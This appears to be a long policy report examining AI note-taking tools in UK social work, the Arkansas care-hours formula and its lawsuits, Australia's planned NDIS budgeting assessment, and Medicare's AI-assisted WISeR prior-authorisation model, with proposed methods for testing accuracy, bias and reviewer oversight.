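Councils and suppliers rely on social workers to catch such mistakes, but nobody has settled how carefully they should check. Some interviewees read a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. None thought errors were getting through in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Some social workers must therefore be missing errors without realising it, perhaps partly because of automation bias.

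Bias is even harder to catch than invented details, as Parker points out about slight but persistent gender bias. The London study shows why. A social worker who reads a draft about a woman never sees what the software would have written about an otherwise identical man.

Interviews like these can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. Bruff said it was hard to tell how common the errors were, because councils mostly evaluate the tools one at a time and look for savings. Some councils had done thorough evaluations that included people with experience of care, while others wanted to but lacked the money. Parker adds that councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias to help them choose one.

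### Hours saved in council pilots

Social workers have good reasons to want these tools. According to Parker, they spend only about 20% of the working week in direct contact with the people they support. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that his children and families staff were working nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. In a pilot with the adult protection team, Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week on average. Staff also said they could give people more attention when they weren't typing.

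Morgan requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. He trained 1,100 people but let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Making the tool optional is a sensible way to introduce it, but means the most satisfied users may not be typical. He plans to wait a full year and then repeat his original study of how staff spend their time, which should give better evidence than estimates from a pilot.

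Other councils report similar savings. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners in a 20-person pilot reported saving about 11 hours a week. In *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*, System C, a competing supplier, claims a 68% efficiency gain in documentation. Staff quoted in Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reported less administration and better contact with people, but had doubts about accuracy.

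The government's main example is Swindon, where the supplier says an independent evaluation found a 63% cut in administrative time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours, a 63% cut, and that the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30.

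The department does not fully explain why the conversation became shorter. Some of the original 90 minutes probably went on typing. Morgan said that manual recording could take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, but removing even 40% would leave 54 minutes. If the rest of the reduction came from talking less, people had less chance to mention their needs, and even an accurate summary would omit any they did not mention.

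Social workers may not keep the time saved either. Morgan says he did not buy the tool to cut costs, but System C advertises extra assessments without extra staff. Worcestershire council is cutting more than 20 social care jobs, which an AI tool could help replace, according to *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026). If managers count the hours saved before staff have checked the drafts, staff are likely to check them less thoroughly.

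Public support for AI notes depends on a social worker checking them. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) studied opinions of the technology in social care in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. At the webinar, Meers described an experiment that randomly assigned English carers to read about an assessment with manual notes, with AI notes that a social worker checked, or with AI notes and no mention of checking. Ratings fell sharply when checking was not mentioned. Carers rated the assessment with checked AI notes higher than the one with manual notes on transparency and on having enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

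In March 2026 the government acknowledged in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how the technology was being used. In November it issued its first national guidance on AI for adult and children's services in England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory and as a foundation for later work. The figures announced with it cover time but not the accuracy of records or the support people received.

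### What a proper test would measure

A test should compare AI summaries with the notes social workers write themselves, which also contain mistakes. Parker accepts that a well-used tool may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. Researchers at the University of Oxford have planned a suitable comparison for general practice, in which groups of doctors and patients review recordings of appointments and compare the doctor's notes with the AI's. In social care, a test could measure five things.

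| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Omissions | Share of the relevant facts in the recording that the record leaves out |
| Inventions | Share of statements in the record that the recording does not support |
| Changes of tone | Differences between summaries when only the person's gender, ethnicity or accent changes |
| Editing effort | Minutes spent checking, and share of deliberately planted errors that staff find |
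| Effect on the decision | Difference in support when assessors read different summaries of the same person |

Reviewers should score omissions and inventions separately, because a tool could avoid inventions by writing very little, or avoid omissions by copying out the whole conversation. They should also weight each fact by its importance to the assessment, since omitting a pet's name matters less than omitting a fall. The person who was visited should help draw up the list of facts, because they know best what they were trying to explain.

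Researchers could test whether social workers' checks work by planting errors in AI drafts. If one draft in 20 contained a serious fabrication and social workers caught 90% of them, one record in 200 would still contain a fabrication, or 50 a year in a council that files 10,000 records annually. Researchers would have to plant misleading emphasis as well as false statements, and remove everything they had planted before the records went on file.

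To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could give assessors written cases and ask how many hours of care each person should have. Half of the assessors would read one summary of a person and half would read the other. Assessors disagree even about identical cases, so the test needs many judgments. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the standard formula is:

judgments per version = 2 × 7.85 × (s ÷ d)²

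Here s is the standard deviation of the awards, which measures how widely they vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s were 5 hours a week and d were 1 hour, the test would need about 390 judgments for each version. Forty assessors judging 20 people each could provide roughly that many. If every assessor read ten summaries of each kind, a generous assessor would raise both averages equally.

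This experiment would be cheap, and nobody's care would depend on it. It would best represent decisions by managers who know a person only from the file. To study decisions by social workers who have met the person, researchers would need a field trial that randomly assigned some of them to use the tool, as the Kenyan trial did with clinical officers. They could then compare the two groups on the support people received and on how often a later review found a need the first assessment had missed.

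## Algorithms that set disability support in Arkansas and Australia

In British councils, a social worker or manager still decides how much care someone gets, even when software has summarised the file. In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to set the hours of care in ARChoices, a programme that helps people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and serves about 8,000 elderly and disabled people whose needs would qualify them for a nursing home. Nearly half of them lost hours under the formula, and lawsuits exposed errors in it. From April 2027, Australia plans to calculate disability budgets from a standard assessment.

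### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Until 2013, a state nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of support to give. The nurse then used ArPath, a longer assessment with more than 280 questions, but still decided the hours. From January 2016, software set the hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that sued the state.

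The nurse scored most everyday activities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). A formula called Resource Utilization Groups then used a flowchart to sort the person into one of 23 groups, based on about 60 of the answers, including diagnoses. Each group had a fixed number of hours a week. Researchers had designed the groups, but the state chose the hours, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. So even if the formula ranked people correctly by need, the state could have given all of them too few hours.

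Under the old programmes, people could get up to 48 or 56 hours of care a week, depending on their age. The formula limited most people to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people had lost hours, but the state produced no figures on how many hours they had lost or how many people had gained hours. Of about 100 people who went to Legal Aid, most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People with large losses are the most likely to look for a lawyer, so these cases don't show the typical loss.

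State officials justified the change by saying that leaving the decision to nurses allowed favouritism. The federal Medicaid agency had also approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Creating ARChoices, which merged two older programmes, also let the state clear a waiting list of 554 people. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that one legislator asked whether the state was paying for this by cutting other people's care.

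### Errors that came out at trial

The formula cut care for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. During the trial, the formula's inventor, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, worked through Jacobs's assessment and found that the state's software had put her in too mild a category, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

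The contractor that supplied the software had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes, and had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The Markup (2020) reported that the two problems reduced care hours for hundreds of people. Fries later told the state that leaving out diabetes had harmed about 19% of beneficiaries. He did not call the omission an error, because New York used the same version, but he thought the version that counted diabetes fitted Arkansas slightly better. The contractor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was a mistake.

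The official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could. The nurses who entered the answers did not understand it either, so they could not tell when a result was wrong.

Contestability means that an affected person can learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. In Arkansas, people could not learn the reasons. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, said that at one point before the ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won. This low success rate is not evidence that the other 187 had the right hours, because none of them could have known about a coding error.

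### The court orders and the replacement

In November 2016 the federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the explanation had to be in plain language, refer to the method, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health and the reduction. Courts had already faulted Alaska and Idaho for notices that did not explain such cuts. Arkansas promised to correct its notices for everyone in the programme but kept using the formula.

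Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. They argued the state had not properly told the public about the formula before adopting it. They also said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In that decision, the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

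The state brought the same formula back through an emergency rule. The judge blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). It was difficult to go back to having nurses decide the hours, because the federal Medicaid agency had told Arkansas that it could not rely on their discretion (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*).

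These rulings concerned explanations and procedure, not how many hours of care anyone needed. The state could have complied with them by using a well-publicised formula that still gave people too little care.

In January 2019 Arkansas moved to an assessment called ARIA. Nurses from Optum, a private company, ask the questions, and an algorithm puts people into tiers that determine whether they are eligible. The state then draws up a plan of services. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, a later rule proposal added the tier rules for ARChoices to a public manual. Having the rules there should make mistakes easier to spot.

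The new system led to another lawsuit, by three people who lost some or all of the 30 to 33 hours of care they had been getting each week. The state made the cuts while their appeals were pending, which Medicaid rules forbid if the person appeals in time. The state said this was a mistake. Two of the three went without services for about three months and the other for about two. In 2023 the state settled for $460,000, including $120,000 for each of them (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). It also agreed to give people more time to appeal without losing their benefits in the meantime (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements*, 2023).

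Other states are now having similar disputes. After Nebraska adopted a tool from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas formula, nearly 900 residents with developmental disabilities lost funding, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Ohio and Indiana are introducing the tool too. One of the Nebraskans has asked a court to stop the state from using its current process until that process meets legal standards, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

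### How one wrong answer can cost 12 hours

A much simpler formula shows how a small mistake can have a large effect. The numbers are invented, but the 0 to 6 scale and the activities come from the Arkansas assessment. The formula checks whether the person has a listed diagnosis, such as cerebral palsy, then counts how many of four activities score 4 or more. A score of 4 or more means that the person needs at least "extensive assistance" with that activity.

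| Hours of care a week | Two or fewer activities at 4 or more | Three or four activities at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No listed diagnosis | 16 | 24 |
| Listed diagnosis | 26 | 38 |

Suppose a woman with cerebral palsy scores 4 for turning over in bed, 5 for using the toilet, 4 for getting on and off it, and 2 for eating. Three of her scores are 4 or more, so she should get 38 hours.

If the nurse enters 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 for turning over in bed, only two scores reach the threshold. The woman's total score falls by just one point, from 15 to 14, but she loses 12 hours of care a week, nearly a third. If the nurse enters everything correctly but the software fails to recognise cerebral palsy, the woman gets 24 hours a week, a loss of 14.

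She could spot both mistakes if the letter listed her scores and the diagnoses the formula had counted, but neither if it gave only the new number of hours.

### Australia's plan for April 2027

The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under the new system, a trained assessor will interview participants using the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). The interview will cover 12 areas of life, such as mobility and personal care, and a separate questionnaire will cover the person's circumstances. The assessor will then write a report, which staff will turn into a budget using a fixed method. *New framework planning*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes five ways of setting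 the amounts.

| How the method sets the amount | Example |
|---|---|
| Hours needed, multiplied by the cost per hour | Help at home |
| Level of need, converted into a budget | Support in the community |
| Approved quote or benchmark price | Changes to the home |
| Policy decision | Behaviour support |
| Single fixed amount | Managing the plan |

Converting levels of need into budgets most resembles what Arkansas did, and it carries the same risk that a small difference in an assessment will move someone to a lower level.

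Each budget must be derived from the assessment report by a method set out in rules, according to the NDIA's *a new way of planning*. The change will start in April 2027, not mid-2026 as the agency had earlier planned, and will take several years. The detailed rules were still being developed and tested when the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing issued its fact sheet. Public consultation on the wider NDIS changes, including updated planning rules, was due to run from 3 August to 31 October 2026, according to the department's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub*.

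The government's main argument is consistency: if every budget is calculated in the same way, people with similar needs will get similar funding. It also says the new assessment will leave people with less evidence to collect. Cost is another reason, as the department says NDIS spending is rising too fast to be sustainable. Consistency and savings need separate tests, because a method can treat everyone alike and still give them all too little.

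Many disabled people are worried. *New framework planning* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of an earlier consultation, lists fears of bias and of losing funding for reports by therapists and other health professionals. People did not understand how I-CAN scores would affect their budgets, and wanted to know how AI or other computer systems would be involved and who would check them. In *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*, the disability blogger commongrounddisability asked whether the government was bringing back the independent assessments it had dropped in 2021 after protests, and objected that the part that determines the budget was still unpublished. The fact sheet has since answered some of these concerns, but nobody could calculate their own budget from it.

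The NDIA said in its *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025) that I-CAN "is not a computer algorithm". That is fair, since I-CAN is an interview. But nurses in Arkansas also interviewed people, and the problems there came from the formula that used the answers.

### Who could correct a budget

The NDIA promises that trained staff will always approve plans, but those staff have to follow the budget rules. *They calling it Robo Plan*, from the disability services website MyCareSpace, reports that under the version outlined in late 2025, staff would sign the plan but couldn't adjust the amount. *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, from the care provider Carevo, adds that staff could ask for a new assessment. Neither source is official, and the final rules may differ. If staff can't change a wrong amount, their approval will be a weak safeguard.

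Giving staff more freedom would bring back some of the inconsistency that the government wants to remove. Fries has suggested giving people some room to adjust his formulas' results. The NDIA could require written reasons for each change and count the changes. If staff kept raising the budgets of people with one condition, that would be good evidence that the method underestimates those people's needs.

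A law passed in August 2026 lets participants ask for an early reassessment if their needs or living arrangements have changed significantly and for the long term. The NDIA then has 90 days to decide whether to do one, according to its *Securing the NDIS for future generations*. This does not fix a budget that was wrong from the start. People in the consultation asked for clear ways to dispute decisions.

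Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of medical device software including artificial intelligence* (2026). In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reported in September that I-CAN might meet this definition and that nobody had asked the TGA to approve it. Her evidence was an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate, so the legal question remains open. Even if the TGA did regulate I-CAN, it would probably examine the assessment and not how much money the government provides based on the results.

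### Whether two assessors agree

Weisenberger also reported that I-CAN had not been properly validated or independently reviewed. The NDIA says the tool is based on extensive research and has been in use for 20 years. A customised version has been used in a programme for older Australians for more than four years. That experience is useful, but a tool that works well for planning support may not be accurate enough to set a budget that staff can't adjust.

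The government's case for consistency depends on inter-rater reliability, which is how far different assessors agree about the same person. To measure it, two assessors should interview each person separately. Having both score the same recording would be cheaper, but it would miss differences in the questions they ask, and an I-CAN interview leaves the assessor some freedom over these. Researchers often correct the agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa:

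kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If assessors put 80% of people at the same level and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.71. When the level determines a person's budget, testers should also publish the differences in dollars, because a one-level disagreement may change the budget by $1,000 or by $50,000.

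Stability is a separate question. In a test-retest study, the same person has a second assessment a few weeks later, when their needs have not changed. The expected error in a single score is:

standard error = s × √(1 − r)

Here s is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test-retest reliability, from 0 to 1. Even if r is 0.9, the standard error is about 3.2 points when s is 10 points. Two scores for the same person could easily differ by up to 9 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.2) even though their condition had not changed. If each level covered 10 points, many people would move up or down a level because of this error alone.

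De Liban said Arkansas assessments gave very different scores to people whose condition had not changed. Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens. A published retest of a few hundred Arkansans would have done much to resolve this disagreement.

### Whether the score tracks real need

Assessors can agree and still be wrong. An assessor in Arkansas recorded one person as having no foot problems because the person was an amputee, and a second assessor following the same instructions might have entered the same answer. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, which in this case is the need for support.

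Testers could ask a group of participants and their carers to keep diaries for two weeks of the help the participants need, including help they do not get. Independent therapists who have not seen the score could then estimate the hours required. If testers compared the score only with the care people already receive, someone who has gone without help for years would seem to need very little.

Testers should compare hours as well as rankings, because if everyone received half the hours they needed, the correlation between hours and need would still be perfect. They should also check the results separately for each main type of disability, and for people whose condition varies from day to day, because a single interview may fall on a good day.

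Once a system is in use, outcomes such as falls, pressure sores and moves into nursing homes can show whether support is too low. The state could also lose much of what it saves by cutting home care if the cuts push people into nursing homes. According to the state's estimates in the Legal Aid handout, the average yearly cost was about $18,000 for a person in ARChoices and $50,000 for someone in a nursing home.

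### A rerun on past cases

Before using a new formula, officials can run it on old assessments and compare the results with the hours people received. Arkansas should have had suitable records, because from 2013 to 2015 its nurses filled in the ArPath assessment but still set the hours themselves.

A rerun has to show the spread of gains and losses as well as the percentage of people who lose hours. In this invented example, two formulas each cut hours for 470 of 1,000 people and divide those hours among the other 530.

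| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose hours | 470 | 470 |
| Total loss | 940 hours a week | 940 hours a week |
| Average loss | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| How the losses fall | All 470 lose 2 hours | 423 lose 1 hour, 47 lose 11 hours |

Losing two hours of care might mean a less tidy house, but losing 11, as Ethel Jacobs did, could leave someone alone and unable to reach the toilet. Formulas that differ in how much care individuals lose could produce the same average and the same 47% figure that the state reported.

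The old hours may also be wrong, since some nurses may have been too generous and others too strict. Reviewers should examine the largest increases and cuts without knowing which figure came from the nurse and which from the formula. Australia could go further with a silent trial, calculating new budgets for current participants while continuing to pay the old ones. Large cuts that proved justified could then be phased in. Fries says he recommends either phasing in cuts or letting people keep their existing care, and that Arkansas ignored his advice.

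### Test cases for the code

Software can apply a sound formula incorrectly. Programmers normally check for this with test cases, which are made-up people whose correct result is already known. Arkansas needed at least one test case for each of its 23 groups and one for each diagnosis that could affect the hours. A test person with cerebral palsy would have exposed the coding mistake before it affected anyone.

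Even ten questions with seven possible answers each have more than 282 million combinations, so programmers can't test them all. They should concentrate on the points where the result changes, such as between a score of 3 and a score of 4. They can also change a test case so that the person's condition is worse, and check that the hours of care never go down. De Liban said that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours because the flowchart sent them to a different group. Fries denied it, and this kind of test could have shown who was right.

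Another check is to have a second team calculate real cases independently, as Fries did for Jacobs. If leaving out diabetes affected 19% of people, a random sample of 20 cases would have a 1.5% chance (0.81²⁰) of including none of them. A few days' work would almost certainly have revealed the problem, provided the second team used the version of the formula that counted diabetes. Rare conditions still need their own test cases, because a random sample may miss them.

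The same methods apply to software that decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit. American states are updating their Medicaid systems on a tight schedule to comply with a 2025 federal law, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Many of the new restrictions don't apply to disabled people, but the software has to record correctly why each person is eligible. A useful test would be to run the old and new versions on the same disabled applicants and find out why any of them lost coverage.

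Australia could publish its test cases with the final budget rules. Disability groups could then add their own cases, such as a person whose epilepsy is severe one week in four, and see what budget the method gives.

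## AI review of treatment requests in Medicare

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model uses AI to help decide whether the government should pay for a particular treatment. This is a yes-or-no decision, whereas the older Arkansas formula calculated how much care a person would get. Private companies review the requests and earn money only from refusals that stand. The most important thing to measure is therefore how many of those refusals are wrong, which can't be determined from appeals.

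### How a request gets an answer

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out the WISeR model in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). WISeR began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These states have 6.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The first year covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose treatments with a history of fraud or overuse and excluded emergencies.

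Before giving one of these treatments, a doctor can send the patient's records to the company for that state, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise has to review every refusal. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

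Before anyone can appeal against a refused request, the doctor has to give the treatment, bill Medicare and wait for Medicare to reject the claim. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment to challenge the refusal.

### What the companies earn

Medicare's usual contractors get paid for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. A WISeR company gets a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments it refuses:

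payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in the area when a patient has that treatment. The discount is the share of such bills that Medicare was rejecting as medically unnecessary before WISeR. With a benchmark of $10,000, a discount of 3% and no quality penalty, the company would earn $2,425 for refusing a request and nothing for approving it.

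CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the payment scheme discourages wrong refusals. The reviewing company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, gets only one payment however many times the doctor resubmits, and loses that payment if a later request or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions for accuracy, and it can withhold payment from a company that performs badly or expel it.

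The risk of losing the payment should deter companies from wrong refusals that doctors are likely to fight. It is a much weaker deterrent against those that doctors and patients accept, because a company earns the same $2,425 for an unchallenged wrong refusal as for a correct one. The penalty for poor quality is also small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained CMS's reporting guide through a lawsuit and found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. A company with a 10% cut could make up the loss by refusing 11% more requests (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11), if those refusals stood. Expulsion is a much stronger threat, but it depends on CMS finding the wrong refusals. EFF has shown that companies have an incentive to refuse wrongly, but it has not shown that any company has done so because of it.

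Right and wrong refusals both save money, so savings can't be the measure of success under this kind of contract. Besides measuring accuracy and timeliness, CMS proposed surveying doctors and patients and monitoring hospital admissions, deaths and signs that the original problem persists, such as more prescriptions for painkillers. So far only accuracy and timeliness affect the companies' pay.

CMS picked the six states so that it could compare them with neighbouring states that have the same claims contractor. This design is sensible for measuring spending, but it could easily miss harm to patients. Even 100,000 refusals would affect less than 2% of the beneficiaries in the six states, so harm to those patients might barely change a state's average. To detect it, CMS would have to follow the people whose requests the companies refused.

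### What the released records show

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and over 800 more a month later. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces the second release, which includes letters from early 2026 in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes these letters. The table combines the new records with EFF's earlier findings and with Texas figures from the Washington Post, which appear in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

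| State | Company | Early results and problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote on 27 February |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal missed its extended deadline of 5 February |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Not one of the four companies that received letters |
| Texas | Cohere Health | About 62% of requests approved at first, 84% after physician review |
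| Washington | Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved in the first three months |

Two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients were crying in pain while they waited. These complaints are serious, but neither they nor the letters show how often patients missed treatment they needed.

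The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, its early approval rate would not reflect the quality of its reviews.

High refusal rates don't prove that the refusals were wrong either. Private insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests across three markets in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If CMS was right that doctors often overuse the treatments it picked, WISeR should refuse a larger share than that. Refusal rates will also become harder to compare over time. From July 2026, companies could exempt doctors with at least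 ten requests and an approval rate of at least 90%. As these doctors drop out of the figures, the average refusal rate will rise even if the reviewing stays the same.

CMS stresses in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the coverage rules have not changed and that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. When Medicare began requiring approval for repeated ambulance trips in an earlier programme, an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. This supports requiring approval in advance, but the evaluation did not test companies that use AI and profit from refusals. CMS called the evidence on the technology "nascent".

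Figures on appeals are harder to find. In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) wrote to CMS asking for each state's appeal rate, approvals, refusals, dismissals and waiting times. The House Appropriations Committee has approved a bill that would end funding for WISeR, but the bill has stalled. The temporary spending law that leaves the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why appeals can't measure accuracy

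Suppose a company refuses 100 requests, 10 people appeal and 8 of them win. The overturn rate is 80%, which sounds as if most refusals were wrong. But nobody has checked the other 90. If all of those were right, only 8 of the 100 refusals were wrong. If they were all wrong, the total is 98. In general:

lowest share wrong = wins ÷ refusals

highest share wrong = (refusals − lost appeals) ÷ refusals

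The 90 refusals that were not appealed may not resemble the 10 that were. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which pushes the overturn rate up, but very ill people may give up even when the refusal was wrong. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing scan, so the original refusal may have been correct on the evidence the company had. Appeals also can't be used to measure wrong approvals, because people only appeal refusals.

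WISeR's appeals will be even less informative. Doctors can resubmit rejected requests without limit, so they will probably get many mistaken rejections reversed before an appeal is possible. Appeals will come only from those who went ahead with the treatment after a rejection.

A lawsuit over another tool, nH Predict, involves a more extreme version of the same problem. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used the tool to predict how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, families sued in Minnesota, claiming that the company relied on it to cut off care for people in its private Medicare plans. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, though press reports called it an error rate. On the families' figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals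 and about 180 wins, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The company had until 29 April 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. If the documents show how often staff departed from the prediction, they will be better evidence of the tool's influence than the appeals.

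### Blind review of a random sample

A random sample avoids the problem because every refusal has the same chance of selection, whether or not anybody complained. Independent clinicians would receive the records exactly as the company had them, without the decision or the AI's recommendation. Two of them would judge each case separately against Medicare's rules, and a third would settle disagreements. For a sample of n cases with a share p wrong, the 95% margin of error is about:

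margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In this invented example, a company has refused 3,000 requests and approved 7,000, and the clinicians check 400 of each.

| | Wrong in the sample | 95% range | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 of 400 (15%) | 11.5% to 18.5% | 450 of 3,000 |
| Approvals | 20 of 400 (5%) | 2.9% to 7.1% | 350 of 7,000 |

The range for refusals has now narrowed from 90 percentage points to 7. Sampling the approvals matters too, because in WISeR they are the only decisions software can make alone. A company could also avoid wrong refusals by approving everything, as Innovaccer initially planned.

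With both samples, CMS could work out how often patients who qualify for treatment are wrongly refused. About 7,100 requests deserved approval (6,650 correct approvals plus 450 wrong refusals), so 6% of them were wrongly refused. At 20 minutes per judgment, two clinicians reading all 800 cases would need about 530 hours between them, plus some time for the third clinician. That is a modest amount of work for a programme that affects six states.

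The clinicians should judge whether each refusal was right given the documents the company had, and whether the patient met the criteria. The second judgment may require more records from the doctor. CMS lets companies refuse requests because of technical errors or insufficient paperwork, so a company's refusals could all be right given the documents it had, even if many of the patients met the criteria.

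CMS already audits the companies. EFF's list of released records includes a guide to those audits but no audit results. Whether the audits can settle the matter depends on how CMS selects the cases and whether the auditors know the original decision. Sampling the refusals that CMS is about to pay the companies for would be particularly useful, because nobody has successfully challenged them and any mistakes among them have escaped every other check.

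### Whether the human reviewer makes a difference

CMS's main safeguard is that a clinician reviews each refusal. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports EFF's concern that these clinicians may lack the time and authority to overrule the software. The clinicians also work for companies that earn more when refusals stand.

The simplest check is time per case, which software can log. A clinician who signs 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, hardly enough to read a patient's notes and scan reports. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the record, since it may be open on the screen while they do something else.

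CMS could also count how often clinicians reject the software's proposed refusals. A low rate might mean that clinicians accept whatever the software proposes, or that the software is usually right, so CMS would also need a blind audit to tell which. If the audit found that 15% of proposed refusals were wrong but clinicians rejected only 2%, they would be catching at most 2 in 15 of the errors.

In Texas, physician review raised approvals from 62% to 84% of requests, so 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were eventually approved. If physicians checked the software's decisions before any refusal went out, they were not simply accepting them. If they stepped in only after doctors objected, more than half of the first refusals were overturned, and those patients waited unnecessarily.

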